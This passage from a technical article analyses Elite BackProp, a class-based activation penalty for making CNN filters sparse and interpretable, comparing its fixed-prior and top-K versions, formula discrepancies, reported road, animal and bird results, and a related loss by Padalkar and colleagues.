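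where $\hat y_1$ is the probability that the network gives to class 1. Suppose filter 3 from the example, which has $p = 0$ for class 1, is nevertheless good evidence for class 1, with a weight difference of 0.5, and let $\lambda$ be 0.01. If the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, the first term is −0.05 and the second is 0.01, so training raises filter 3 in spite of the table. At a probability of 0.99, the first term has shrunk to −0.005, and training lowers the filter. The penalty therefore has most influence on images that the network already classifies with confidence.

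Neither term depends on what the filter responds to within the image. A filter that the table favours only for cats incurs no penalty on pictures of cats, whether it responds to heads, legs or both. The penalty only discourages the filter from responding to pictures of other classes.

### Uniform, sparse, dense and overlapping tables

The simplest table divides the filters equally among the classes. Kasioumis and Inakoshi call this a uniform prior. For three kinds of road and a layer of 150 filters, they reserved filters 1 to 50 for the first class, 51 to 100 for the second and 101 to 150 for the third.

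A dense prior encourages each class to use a large share of the layer's filters. Kasioumis and Inakoshi expect this to leave redundant filters if the network has more than the task needs, because several of the free filters can learn the same thing. The uniform road table is rather dense by that standard, since it is hard to think of fifty separate things that distinguish a highway from a street.

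A sparse prior favours only a few filters per class. Some filters may have probability 0 for every class, so the user can remove them after training. Kasioumis and Inakoshi hope that favouring so few filters will make each one capture the most useful information. It could also have the opposite effect, which they do not discuss. If the prior favours five filters for a class and the network needs eight object parts to recognise it, the easiest solution may be for some filters to respond to more than one part.

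The rows of the table can also overlap, which lets classes share a concept in Algorithm I. In one of the application's examples, filters 12, 25 and 37 each belong to one of three classes, while filter 18 can respond to both class 1 and class 2 without penalty. If the table reserves a tree filter for forest roads, the filter is penalised for responding to trees beside a highway. If its probability is 1 for forest roads, highways and streets, it can respond to trees in all three.

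Without an overlap, each class that needs a tree filter gets its own, much like the duplicate filters of the template method. Kasioumis and Inakoshi criticise the template method for this duplication, yet their own uniform table has no overlaps. They concede that the table leads to some redundancy, which they say is "very common in neural networks".

An overlap lets two classes share a filter for the same concept, but does not make them do so. Filter 18 incurs no penalty if it responds to wheels in both classes, or if it responds to wheels in class 1 and legs in class 2. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a filter much like the second case in an ordinary network. With disjoint rows, the penalty would at least push such a filter to stop responding to one of the two classes.

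### Choosing the table

To plan overlaps, the user has to decide how many filters each combination of classes should share. Three classes give seven combinations (three single classes, three pairs and all three together), while 200 classes give 19,900 pairs alone. The user would also have to know in advance which classes have something useful in common, which training the network is partly meant to reveal. Kasioumis and Inakoshi acknowledge that the problem is combinatorial and that a bad table can cause the redundancy it was meant to prevent, and they developed Algorithm II for this reason.

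They did write a table for CUB200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. It assigns each species five of the 1,000 filters, with no overlaps. A filter that detects a kind of wing shared by twenty species would therefore be penalised for responding to nineteen of them. They report no results for this table, and the bird results in the application come from Algorithm II. Their evidence for Algorithm I is therefore limited to a task with three classes.

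For an already trained network, they propose a way to fill in the table automatically. The program passes all training images of a class through the network and ranks the filters by their average activation. The top $K$ get probability 1 for that class and the rest get 0. The program then trains the network further with this table fixed. Classes share a filter whenever it ranks in the top $K$ for more than one of them.

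This saves the user from guessing, but it also builds on whatever the filters already respond to. Since the ranking uses the average over the whole map, a filter that responds to both trees and road markings can easily rank above one that responds only to road markings. The mixed filter then gets probability 1 and is not penalised.

### Smaller activations and larger weights

A network can also reduce the penalty without changing what any filter responds to. If $\alpha$ is positive, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and its outgoing weights by $1/\alpha$ therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls this a rescaling symmetry.

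In the example with four filters, setting $\alpha$ to ½ for the whole layer reduces the activations to 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, and the penalty falls from 0.7 to 0.35 for class 1, or from 2.4 to 1.2 for class 2. The weights in the next layer double, so if filter 1 contributed 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 to a class score before, for example, it now contributes 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6. The classification loss is unchanged, so the total loss is lower. After ten halvings the penalty for class 2 would be about 0.002, but filter 1 would still respond to class 2 as strongly, relative to class 1, as it did at the start.

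Kasioumis and Inakoshi point out that a network could cancel the effect of the penalty by learning arbitrarily large weights, so they recommend L2 regularisation (also called ridge) on the layer after the penalised one. This adds a second penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights in that layer.

How well this works depends on the balance between the two penalties. Let $a$ be the activation penalty, including $\lambda$, and $b$ the weight penalty. Halving the activations and doubling the weights changes their sum from $a + b$ to $a/2 + 4b$, since doubling a weight quadruples its square. This lowers the sum only if $a$ is more than six times as large as $b$. The remedy therefore limits the shrinking but does not prevent it, and raising $\lambda$ without strengthening the weight penalty allows the activations to shrink further.

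A weight penalty on one layer may also fail if more layers follow. The next layer could keep its weights unchanged and pass on smaller values, which the layer after that could scale back up. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) shows more generally that networks can shift the scale of weights between layers, and argues that this makes ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared weights of all layers, ineffective in deep networks. Kasioumis and Inakoshi's road network avoids this problem because the penalised filters feed directly into the final layer.

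It is unclear how much networks exploit rescaling in practice. Kasioumis and colleagues left the extra weight penalty out of their main experiments with the top-K version, and report that adding it made no significant difference in preliminary tests. But they trained with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a fiftieth of the rate in the road experiments with a fixed prior, and the weights can't grow much at that rate.

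### Results on three kinds of road

The only published results for the fixed prior seem to come from the patent application, which is not peer-reviewed. Kasioumis and colleagues' workshop paper tests only the top-K version, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes only that version.

The European Patent Office granted a European patent on the method in December 2023 (*A Method of Using Clustering-Based Regularization in Training a Deep Neural Network*, 2023). In the United States, an examiner rejected Kasioumis and Inakoshi's application for the fourth time in February 2026, after the inventors had narrowed its main claims to sparse priors. The examiner considered the method an abstract mathematical idea and an obvious combination of earlier work. Neither decision is evidence about whether the filters respond to single concepts, because patent offices do not repeat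 the experiments.

The experiments use about 15,000 photographs of forest roads, highways and streets from the Places365 scene dataset. In the first experiment, Kasioumis and Inakoshi trained a network from scratch for 60 epochs (passes through the training images), with the uniform prior and an L2 penalty of strength 0.01 on the next layer. It classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. They give no result for the same network without the activation penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty reduced accuracy. Kasioumis and colleagues report 87.46% for an unpenalised VGG-16 on the same three classes, but that network started from weights trained on ImageNet.

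The average activations followed the table, with filters 1 to 50 responding most to the first class, 51 to 100 to the second and 101 to 150 to the third. (The application's caption for this plot attributes it to the top-K version, but the description of the experiment makes clear that it belongs to the uniform prior.) This confirms that the penalty can make filters class-selective, as it directly trains them to be.

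To see what the filters responded to, Kasioumis and Inakoshi took the ten test images with the highest activation for each filter and masked out the regions where the response was weak. They show filters that detect trees in the first class, traffic signs in the second, and "buildings-sky" in the third. The last sounds like two concepts. They present these as examples and do not say how many of the 150 filters were as easy to name. They also did not check for duplicates, although their table makes duplicates likely. Traffic signs are common on both highways and streets, so each of the two blocks may contain its own filter for them.

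The second experiment started from a trained version of VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer has 150 filters. Kasioumis and Inakoshi built a sparse prior from the 20 filters with the highest average activation for each class, then trained the network further. With three classes, the prior favoured at most 60 filters, so at least 90 had probability 0 for every class.

They counted a filter as active on an image if its activation was more than one standard deviation above its average. On images of forest roads, the average number of active filters fell from 30.7 to 4.5. If they recalculated the thresholds after training, as their description suggests, rescaling alone could not have caused this drop, because halving a filter's activations would also halve its threshold.

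The fall is large, but there is no comparison with a network that received the same extra training without the penalty. The table favoured 20 filters for forest roads, but only 4.5 were active on a typical image, so at least 15 of the favoured filters were below their thresholds on average. This is consistent with a penalty that holds down the disfavoured filters and leaves the others to the classification loss. The strict threshold will also have contributed, since a filter that responds almost equally to all three classes can rarely rise a full standard deviation above its own average.

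Kasioumis and Inakoshi then extracted rules from the networks before and after this training. In the road network, the penalty led to fewer rules with no loss of accuracy. They repeated the test on a version without the pooling layer that averages each feature map before the final layer. In that version, the rules used fewer different filters, but accuracy dropped slightly.

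## Penalising all but the top-K filters of each class

With a fixed prior, the user must decide before training which filters may respond to which class. In Algorithm II, the user instead picks a number, K, and the training program keeps a running record of how strongly each filter has responded to each class. The K filters with the strongest record for a class form its elite, and on images of that class the program penalises only the filters outside the elite. Kasioumis and colleagues tested this version in their 2021 workshop paper.

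### Running totals and the elite

The program stores one list of totals per class, with an entry for every filter in the chosen layer. All totals start at zero. For each batch of training images, the program goes through these steps:

1. Pass each image through the network and average every filter's feature map, which gives the activation $A_{ij}$ of filter $j$ on image $i$.
2. Add the activations to the totals of the image's class: $D^{c_i} \leftarrow D^{c_i} + (A_{i1}, A_{i2}, \dots)$.
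3. For each class, rank the filters by their totals and make the top K the elite.
4. Calculate the penalty, add it to the classification loss and update the network's weights.

The penalty is the same sum as with a fixed prior, in which each activation has the weight $1-p_{jc}$, but the program now recalculates the probabilities $p_{jc}$ for every batch. Let $T_c$ be the K-th highest total for class $c$, which belongs to the weakest member of the elite. Kasioumis and colleagues define

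$$p_{jc} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if filter } j \text{ is in the elite of class } c,\\[4pt] 1 - \dfrac{D^c_j}{T_c} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The weight is therefore 0 for the top K filters and $D^c_j/T_c$ for every other filter. Suppose four filters have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 6 for the class "highway", and K is 2. Then $T_c$ is 80, and the penalty weights are 0, 0, 60/80 = 0.75 and 6/80 = 0.075.

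No total outside the elite can exceed $T_c$, so the weights always lie between 0 and 1. The formula compares totals only within a class, so it doesn't matter if one class has more training images than another.

Each class has its own ranking of filters, so a single tree filter can be in the top K for all three kinds of road without anyone planning the overlap.

The formula doesn't reward the elite filters. It gives them a penalty weight of zero, so only the classification loss trains them, as with a probability of 1 in Algorithm I. Kasioumis and Inakoshi nevertheless write that the method rewards these filters, and Padalkar and colleagues, who used it in NeSyFOLD, write that it reinforces them.

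### Which filters the penalty hits hardest

In the example, filter 3 narrowly misses the elite, and its penalty weight is ten times that of filter 4, which hardly responds to highways. Kasioumis and Inakoshi describe the opposite in their patent application, writing that for filters outside the elite, "a lower rank results in bigger penalty". But the application's listing of Algorithm II contains the same formula as the workshop paper, so its explanation conflicts with its own formula.

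Even if we reconcile the two by taking "lower rank" to mean a smaller rank number, so that third place is lower than fourth, the formula still conflicts with the meaning of $p_{jc}$. Kasioumis and colleagues describe it as the probability that a filter is active on a class, judged by how often and how strongly it has responded so far. Yet the formula gives filter 3 a probability of 0.25 and filter 4, which has a tenth of filter 3's total, a probability of 0.925. A filter that had never responded to highways would get a probability of 1, the same as the elite.

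The most likely explanation is a mix-up between $p$ and $1-p$. Kasioumis and Inakoshi also describe a variant that penalises every filter, with smaller penalties for the elite. They divide by the highest total instead of the K-th highest, and call the expression $1 - D^c_j/D^c_{\max}$ the "penalty". If it is the penalty weight, the four filters get 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.94, and the elite are penalised less than the others. In the workshop paper, the same expression is a probability, which makes the weights 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.06, so the strongest filter is penalised most.

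The blog post *The ERIC system and its applications* describes a simpler method, which is to train the network, find the top K filters for each class once, then train again with a penalty on all the others. It doesn't mention grading the penalty by rank. The method is similar to using the fixed table that Kasioumis and Inakoshi built from the 20 strongest filters of an already trained network.

| Version | Total 100 | Total 80 | Total 60 | Total 6 |
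|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Formula reversed to fit the prose | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.925 |
| Elite chosen once, equal penalty for the rest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty on all filters, as printed in the workshop paper | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Penalty on all filters, reversed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.94 |

These versions would train different networks. The penalty pushes down each active cell of a feature map in proportion to the penalty weight, so the printed formula most strongly suppresses the filters just below the top K. This should open a clear gap between the top K and the runners-up, but filters with very low totals can keep their faint responses with almost no penalty. The reversed formula would remove the faint responses but penalise the runners-up only lightly, so more than K filters might remain active on a class.

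The choice also affects how easily classes can share a filter. Suppose K is 25 and a tree filter ranks first for forest roads but 30th for highways, where its total is 90% of the 25th-highest. The printed formula gives it a weight of 0.9 on highway images, and the reversed formula gives it 0.1. The reversed formula seems better if the goal is a single tree filter for all roads.

The published results don't reveal which formula the researchers used. There seems to be no public code for Elite BackProp, and Padalkar and colleagues report that the code for ERIC, the Elite BackProp group's rule-extraction system, is proprietary. Anyone reproducing the method should probably try both formulas.

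### Totals that never fade

Old responses count as much as recent ones in the totals. If the next highway image produces activations of 2, 1, 3 and 0 in the four filters, the totals become 102, 81, 63 and 6. Filter 3 responded most strongly to this image, but it remains outside the top K, and under the printed formula its penalty weight rises slightly, to 63/81, or 0.78.

The longer training lasts, the harder it is for a filter outside a class's top K to replace one inside it. Suppose that, for 50 epochs, a filter in the top K averages 2.0 on highways and one outside it averages 1.0, and that these averages then swap. The second filter needs another 50 epochs to catch up, by which time a 100-epoch run is over. In practice it is at a greater disadvantage, because it is penalised on every highway image in the meantime, while the first filter is not.

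The filters that rank highest early on may not be a good choice. In the 2021 experiments, the convolutional layers still had their pretrained ImageNet weights when the penalty began, so the first elites were whichever filters already responded most to roads or animals. As with a table filled in from a trained network, a mixed filter could be exempt from the start. Multiplying the old totals by a number slightly below 1 before each update would let the ranking follow more recent behaviour. Kasioumis and colleagues don't discuss this or report how often the elites changed.

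The ranking also favours filters with large values. A filter that averages 5 on every class would belong to every elite and never be penalised, although it does not help to tell the classes apart. A filter that averages 2 on highways and 0 on everything else could miss the highway elite. This is a problem because the scale of a filter's values is partly arbitrary. The network can raise it and compensate in the next layer, using the same rescaling that lets it escape a fixed prior.

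Averaging over the feature map also favours filters for things that cover a large area. On a 7 by 7 map, a traffic-sign filter with the value 10 in one cell and zero elsewhere has an activation of 0.20. A sky filter with the value 1 in 25 cells and zero elsewhere has an activation of 0.51, so it ranks higher even though its highest value is a tenth of the traffic-sign filter's.

Kasioumis and Inakoshi mention a threshold as an alternative to K. Every filter whose record for a class exceeds the threshold would join the elite, so a class with many distinctive parts could have a larger elite than a simple class. But if the totals only grow, a fixed threshold admits more and more filters. A filter that averages 0.1 on highways would pass a threshold of 1,000 after 10,000 highway images, or about three epochs of the road experiment. A threshold on the average per image would avoid this. The formula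 in the workshop paper also allows a different K for each class, but Kasioumis and colleagues used the same K throughout and left the other options to future work.

### The road and animal experiments

Kasioumis and colleagues used two datasets. The road dataset has the same three classes as the patent application, with 10,444 images for training, 1,500 for validation and 3,054 for testing. The other contains the six PASCAL VOC animals from the template experiments, with 3,341 images for training, 594 for validation and 1,399 for testing.

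Every network was a VGG-16 with ImageNet weights. Kasioumis and colleagues first trained only the final layer for 50 epochs. They then trained all layers for another 100 epochs at a low learning rate, applying the penalty or a competing method to the output of the last convolutional layer, which has 512 filters.

They tried K at 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 300, and $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Suppose, for example, that the 487 filters outside an elite of 25 have an average activation of 0.5 and a penalty weight of 0.4. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the penalty for one image is 0.001 × 487 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.1, which is roughly equal to the classification loss when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty would be a hundred times larger and would far exceed the classification loss on most images.

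For each method, Kasioumis and colleagues selected the settings with the best validation accuracy. When several came within half a percentage point of each other, they chose the one with much higher sparsity. This led to K = 25 and $\lambda = 0.001$ on both datasets. Larger values of K gave lower sparsity, more atoms and lower fidelity, until Elite BackProp performed much like the other methods. They attribute this to redundancy, since most of the 512 filters are not needed to tell three kinds of road or six animals apart. Networks with a small K and $\lambda = 0.01$ took longer to train, some needing the full 100 epochs, whereas those with a higher K and lower $\lambda$ converged in 30 to 50.

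With K = 25, at most 75 of the 512 filters can belong to an elite on the road dataset, and at most 150 on PASCAL VOC. Kasioumis and Inakoshi suggest removing the rest, at least 437 and 362 filters respectively, but don't report trying it.

For NeSyFOLD, Padalkar and colleagues chose K = 5 for tasks with two to five classes and K = 20 for tasks with 10 or 43 classes, with $\lambda = 0.005$ throughout. The smallest K in the 2021 experiments was 10.

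### The competing methods

Kasioumis and colleagues compared Elite BackProp with four other ways of making activations sparse, none of which uses the class labels to decide which filters to suppress.

K-winners-take-all, or k-WTA, keeps the highest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Unlike Elite BackProp, it changes the forward pass and chooses winners separately for each image instead of keeping a group for each class. Its "k" is the fraction of activations it keeps, not the size of an elite.

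Duty Cycle also keeps only the strongest activations, but it starts with few connections into the layer and boosts units that have not been active recently, so that all units are active about equally often. Elite BackProp does not boost inactive filters, so a filter that belongs to no class's elite can become permanently inactive.

Sparseout is a form of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that units depend less on each other. It also penalises the activations raised to a power $q$, and the value of $q$ controls how sparse they become.

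Expected activation sparsity regularisation (EASR) penalises units whose average activation differs from a low target value. Of the methods compared, it is the most similar to Elite BackProp because it also uses a penalty, but its target is the same for every class.

The selection rule left some of these methods with settings that enforce little sparsity. On the road dataset, the chosen k-WTA network kept 80% of its activations. Duty Cycle had a density of 70% on both datasets. For Sparseout, the chosen $q$ was 2.5 on roads and 2 on PASCAL VOC, and a penalty on squares presses on large values but hardly at all on those close to zero. It is therefore unsurprising that Elite BackProp produced sparser activations than these three. (The $\lambda$ reported as best for EASR on PASCAL VOC, 0.00001, is not among the values that Kasioumis and colleagues list as tested, so one of the two must be a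 slip.)

Kasioumis and colleagues did not test the simplest control, a penalty on the activations of all filters regardless of class or rank. They cite earlier work that used such a penalty to speed up computation. Without this control, we don't know how much the elites contribute beyond a general pressure towards smaller activations.

### Accuracy, sparsity and extracted rules

Kasioumis and colleagues measured sparsity in several ways. The Hoyer measure for $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

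$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_i |x_i| \,/ \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

The measure is 1 if a single activation is nonzero and 0 if all are equal. Multiplying all the activations by the same number leaves it unchanged, so a network can't improve it by shrinking the whole layer.

To extract rules, they counted a filter as on if its activation was more than one standard deviation above its average, then trained a decision tree to predict the network's answers. Each path through the tree is a rule, and an atom is a filter that appears in at least one rule. The results below are averages over three runs, with accuracy and fidelity in per cent.

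Road dataset:

| Method | Network accuracy | Hoyer sparsity | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Atoms | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.46 | 0.559 | 78.95 | 82.35 | 44 | 56 |
| Elite BackProp | 89.47 | 0.929 | 84.48 | 89.87 | 12 | 36 |
| Sparseout | 89.03 | 0.633 | 80.64 | 84.84 | 36 | 46 |
| Duty Cycle | 89.16 | 0.741 | 82.16 | 87.11 | 28 | 39 |
| k-WTA | 89.32 | 0.644 | 80.85 | 86.46 | 31 | 45 |
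| EASR | 88.93 | 0.927 | 79.04 | 84.38 | 19 | 36 |

Six PASCAL VOC animals:

| Method | Network accuracy | Hoyer sparsity | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Atoms | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.49 | 0.454 | 57.18 | 57.68 | 54 | 63 |
| Elite BackProp | 89.20 | 0.861 | 71.48 | 72.69 | 26 | 32 |
| Sparseout | 92.20 | 0.488 | 66.98 | 68.26 | 39 | 51 |
| Duty Cycle | 87.53 | 0.619 | 53.45 | 67.33 | 44 | 58 |
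| k-WTA | 91.92 | 0.483 | 70.41 | 71.19 | 48 | 53 |
| EASR | 87.92 | 0.731 | 58.12 | 59.25 | 42 | 41 |

Elite BackProp was two to three percentage points more accurate than ordinary training on both datasets. On roads, all five sparse methods were within about half a point of each other, or some 16 test images, which is too small a difference to rank them. On PASCAL VOC, Sparseout and k-WTA were clearly more accurate than Elite BackProp, by 3.0 and 2.7 points, so either would be a better choice for a user who cares only about classifying animals.

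The advantage of Elite BackProp is in the rules, which use fewer atoms and have higher fidelity. On roads, the number of atoms fell from 44 to 12 and fidelity rose by more than seven points. On PASCAL VOC, atoms fell from 54 to 26 and fidelity rose by 15 points. The number of rules fell less than the number of atoms. The road tree has 36 rules and therefore 35 yes-or-no questions, so it used each of its 12 filters about three times, while the ordinary network's tree used 44 filters for 55 questions. Someone labelling the road filters by hand would have about a quarter as many to label, but would still have 36 rules to read.

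On roads, EASR reached practically the same Hoyer sparsity as Elite BackProp and the same number of rules, but it used 19 atoms instead of 12, and its fidelity was more than five points lower. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain all of Elite BackProp's gain. Grouping the active filters by class probably accounts for some of it.

Some of the gain in fidelity comes from thresholding. Suppose a filter's activation is 5 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.5, its standard deviation 1.5 and its threshold 2.0, so the binary version loses nothing. If a filter's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 5, its threshold is about 3.9, and an activation of 3.8 counts as "off", just as 0 does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* gives the same reason for using Elite BackProp before rule extraction.

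Elite BackProp only partly solves this problem, because its loss doesn't push filters to be either clearly on or clearly off. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues make this criticism in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025) and propose a different loss. One of their methods for choosing filters uses the same totals and top-K rule, but only once, before they apply the loss. Each chosen filter then has a target of 1 on images of its class, and all others have a target of 0. This loss pushes up the response of a top-K filter that responds weakly, which Elite BackProp never does.

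The PASCAL VOC rules are also a poor substitute for the network. With Elite BackProp, the network classified 89.2% of the images correctly and the rules only 71.5%. The two disagreed on more than a quarter of the images. K-WTA's rules came within 1.5 points of the same rate of agreement with their network, but used nearly twice as many atoms.

The Duty Cycle row of the PASCAL VOC results can't be right. The rules are reported to agree with the network on 67.3% of the images, and the network is wrong on 12.5%, so the rules must be correct on at least 54.9%. The reported figure is 53.45%. The error doesn't affect the case for Elite BackProp, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences in these tables.

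### Few atoms without object parts

Kasioumis and colleagues interpret the small number of atoms as a sign that the network combines and reuses simple filters. There is another possibility. Suppose one filter responds to everything that makes up a forest road and another to everything that makes up a highway. Three rules would then be enough:

- If the first filter is on, the image shows a forest road.
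- If the first is off and the second is on, it shows a highway.
- If both are off, it shows a street.

These rules have only two atoms and could have perfect fidelity, but both filters just duplicate the network's answers instead of detecting object parts. The penalty does not discourage such filters, because a filter in the highway elite that responds only to highways is never penalised.

The researchers point to rules for different classes that share filters for trees and buildings, which is evidence against this extreme case. But a filter can also appear in the rules for several classes because it must be on for one and off for another. A count of the filters that belong to more than one elite would be more convincing, but they don't give one.

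### Pictures of single filters

The evidence that the filters respond to single concepts consists of a few pictures. Kasioumis and colleagues show the regions where some filters respond most strongly, in the ordinary network and in the one penalised with Elite BackProp. The regions in the penalised network are smaller and more alike from image to image.

They also follow two filters through training. One responded to trees, road surface and cyclists before the penalty, and only to trees afterwards. It remained active on several classes, most of all on forest roads. The other responded to traffic signs and trees at first and later only to traffic signs, mostly on highways and streets.

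The second example suggests how an activation penalty can separate two concepts. Forest roads have many trees but few traffic signs. If the filter is in the top K for the other two classes but not for forest roads, it is penalised mainly for responding to trees. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to stop responding to trees and keep responding to signs. This could happen even if the filter initially responded more to forest roads than to highways, because the ranking compares filters within each class, and many other filters may respond strongly to the trees on forest roads.

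This works only if the two concepts occur in different classes. The head and legs of a cat, for example, occur in the same class. The road scenes suit the method because they share many objects in different proportions. The animal dataset is harder, and both filters that the researchers follow in detail come from the road dataset.

Kasioumis and colleagues do not say how they selected the filters in their pictures or how many others looked as clear. They used no images with marked objects and no independent judges.

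People still have to name the filters by hand, according to Research Outreach's *Understanding neural networks with neural-symbolic integration* (2021), an article written with the researchers' approval. The researchers hoped to automate this step, but warned that an automatic method depends on a list of existing labels, and that there may be no word in any language for what a filter detects. They developed Elite BackProp partly because ordinary networks often contained filters that responded most strongly to images with nothing obvious in common, or pairs of filters that a person couldn't tell apart. The workshop paper has no measurements of how often either problem remains after training with the penalty.

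### Results on 200 bird species

The patent application reports one more test of the top-K version, on the CUB200-2011 bird photographs. Kasioumis and Inakoshi trained on 5,696 images, fewer than 30 per species, with 1,000 filters in the penalised layer and K = 20. After 88 epochs the network classified 46.75% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.5% for guessing. They report no result for the same network without the penalty.

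Plots of the average activations for two of the species show a few high spikes, as expected, and some filters spike for both. Kasioumis and Inakoshi regard such overlaps as a natural result of concepts that several classes share. In this experiment, however, some overlap was unavoidable, because the top 20 filters for each of 200 species make 4,000 places, and there were only 1,000 filters. The average filter therefore had to be in the top 20 for four species. The road dataset had 75 places and 512 filters, so its classes didn't need to share any, and overlaps there would be better evidence of shared concepts.

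The application also shows images for four filters, which Kasioumis and Inakoshi label "head", "body", "wings" and "tree branches". Tree branches are part of the background, and that filter may help to identify species usually photographed in trees. To make pictures like these, they used two methods that gave similar results. One keeps only the highest 0.5% of a filter's values over all positions and images. On a 7 by 7 map this is about one cell for every four images, so even an ordinary filter would seem to respond to a small region.

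## Choosing between a fixed prior and top-K

Both versions of Elite BackProp add the same kind of penalty to the loss. With a fixed prior, the user sets the penalty weights before training, whereas with top-K the program derives them from the filters' responses.

| | Fixed prior | Top-K |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | A probability for every filter and class, and the penalty's strength $\lambda$ | K and $\lambda$ |
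| When filters get their classes | Before training | In every batch, from all responses so far |
| Can the assignment change? | No | Yes, but less easily as training goes on |
| How classes share a filter | The user gives it a high probability for both | It ranks in the top K for both |
| What controls sparsity | How many high probabilities each class has, and $\lambda$ | K and $\lambda$ |
| How it fails | The table doesn't suit the task, so filters duplicate each other or can't be shared | Filters that already respond to several things, or simply have large values, escape the penalty |

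For a layer of 512 filters and three classes, a fixed prior is a table of 1,536 entries, although a simple pattern can fill it quickly. Kasioumis and Inakoshi call the fixed prior supervised and top-K unsupervised. These terms are a little misleading, because both versions need the class label of every training image. Top-K is unsupervised only in the sense that nobody has to design the table.

### One layer under both penalties

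In this example, a layer has four filters and the task has two classes, forest road and highway. Filter 1 responds to trees, filter 2 to road markings, filter 3 to traffic signs, and filter 4 to almost nothing. Someone using the fixed prior doesn't know this and reserves filters 1 and 2 for forest roads and filters 3 and 4 for highways. For top-K, K is 2. The table shows what happens when the next image is a highway, with that image already included in the totals.

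| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for forest road | 100 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Total for highway | 60 | 80 | 50 | 5 |
| Activation on the new image | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Penalty weight, fixed prior | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost, fixed prior | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty weight, top-K | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Cost, top-K | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

The two penalties fall on opposite filters. The fixed prior costs 2.8 in total and pushes down the tree and road-marking filters. Top-K costs 0.84, nearly all of it for the traffic-sign filter. (The top-K weights follow the formula as printed. The reversed formula would give 0.17 and 0.92, but filters 1 and 2 would still go free.)

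Neither result is good. The fixed prior discourages the road-marking filter from responding to highways, where road markings are most useful. This would matter less in a network that starts from random weights, because no filter would have specialised yet and another could learn road markings. In a pretrained network, the prior conflicts with what the filters already detect.

Top-K has the opposite problem. Filters 1 and 2 are in the top two for both classes, so the penalty never affects them, even if they respond to several concepts. If the two classes have equally many images, the traffic-sign filter is the most selective of the four, with five times as much activation on highways as on forest roads, yet it is the only one with a substantial penalty. The classification loss may keep the penalty from suppressing it.

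A user who knew what the filters responded to could do better than either by assigning filter 1 to both classes and filters 2 and 3 only to highways. The penalty on the highway image would then be only 0.1, and the penalty would push down the responses of filters 2 and 3 to forest roads. This table gives one class three filters and the other class one, which top-K cannot do with the same K for every class. However, users rarely know what the filters will respond to before training.

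### A prior that the program rewrites

Kasioumis and Inakoshi regard top-K as a way of producing a new prior distribution at every iteration, and their patent claims treat it as a special case of training with a prior. This makes sense mathematically, because after each batch the program has a table with one probability per filter and class, like the one a user would write by hand, and uses it in the same penalty. If the program stopped updating the table, the rest of the training would use a fixed prior.

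However, the top-K table is not a prior in the usual sense, because it comes from the data rather than from assumptions made before seeing the data. It also depends on the penalty's earlier effects, since the penalty weakens filters outside the top K and so helps to keep them there. The table therefore changes the responses that the program will use to update it, whereas an analyst who updates a belief doesn't change the next observation by doing so.

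The first table depends on the network's starting weights. If these are random, the filters have not learned anything yet, so the first top K is close to a random choice.

An option between the two versions is a table that the program fills in once from the filters' responses and then keeps fixed. Kasioumis and Inakoshi used such a table for their sparse prior on roads. Padalkar and colleagues did the same in January 2025, in the study that comes closest to testing how much the choice of filters matters. They compared a table of the K most active filters per class with one of K random filters per class, but they also replaced Elite BackProp's penalty with a different loss.

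### A loss that pushes in both directions

Padalkar and colleagues think that extracted rules are less accurate than the network mainly because of the step that reduces activations to "on" or "off". Their loss therefore trains the filters to be clearly one or the other. For filter $k$ and image $i$, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the L2 norm of the feature map, $a_{ik} = \lVert F_{ik} \rVert_2$. This replaces the average that Elite BackProp uses.
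2. Calculate a threshold from the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the filter's norms over the training images: $\theta_k = 0.6\,\mu_k + 0.7\,\sigma_k$.
3. Subtract the threshold and apply the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1: $q_{ik} = 1/(1+e^{-(a_{ik}-\theta_k)})$. A norm exactly at the threshold gives 0.5.
4. Look up the target $t$ in the table. It is 1 if the filter is one of the K chosen for the image's class, and 0 otherwise.
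5. Calculate the binary cross-entropy, which is small when $q_{ik}$ is close to the target:

$$\ell_{ik} = -\,t\,\log q_{ik} - (1-t)\,\log(1-q_{ik}).$$

The program combines these values over all filters and images, and adds the result to the classification loss with weights of 5 and 1.

Suppose a filter's norms have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Its threshold is then 1.8 + 1.4 = 3.2. On an image where the norm is 2.2, the sigmoid gives 0.27. The loss is 1.31 if the target is 1 and 0.31 if it is 0.

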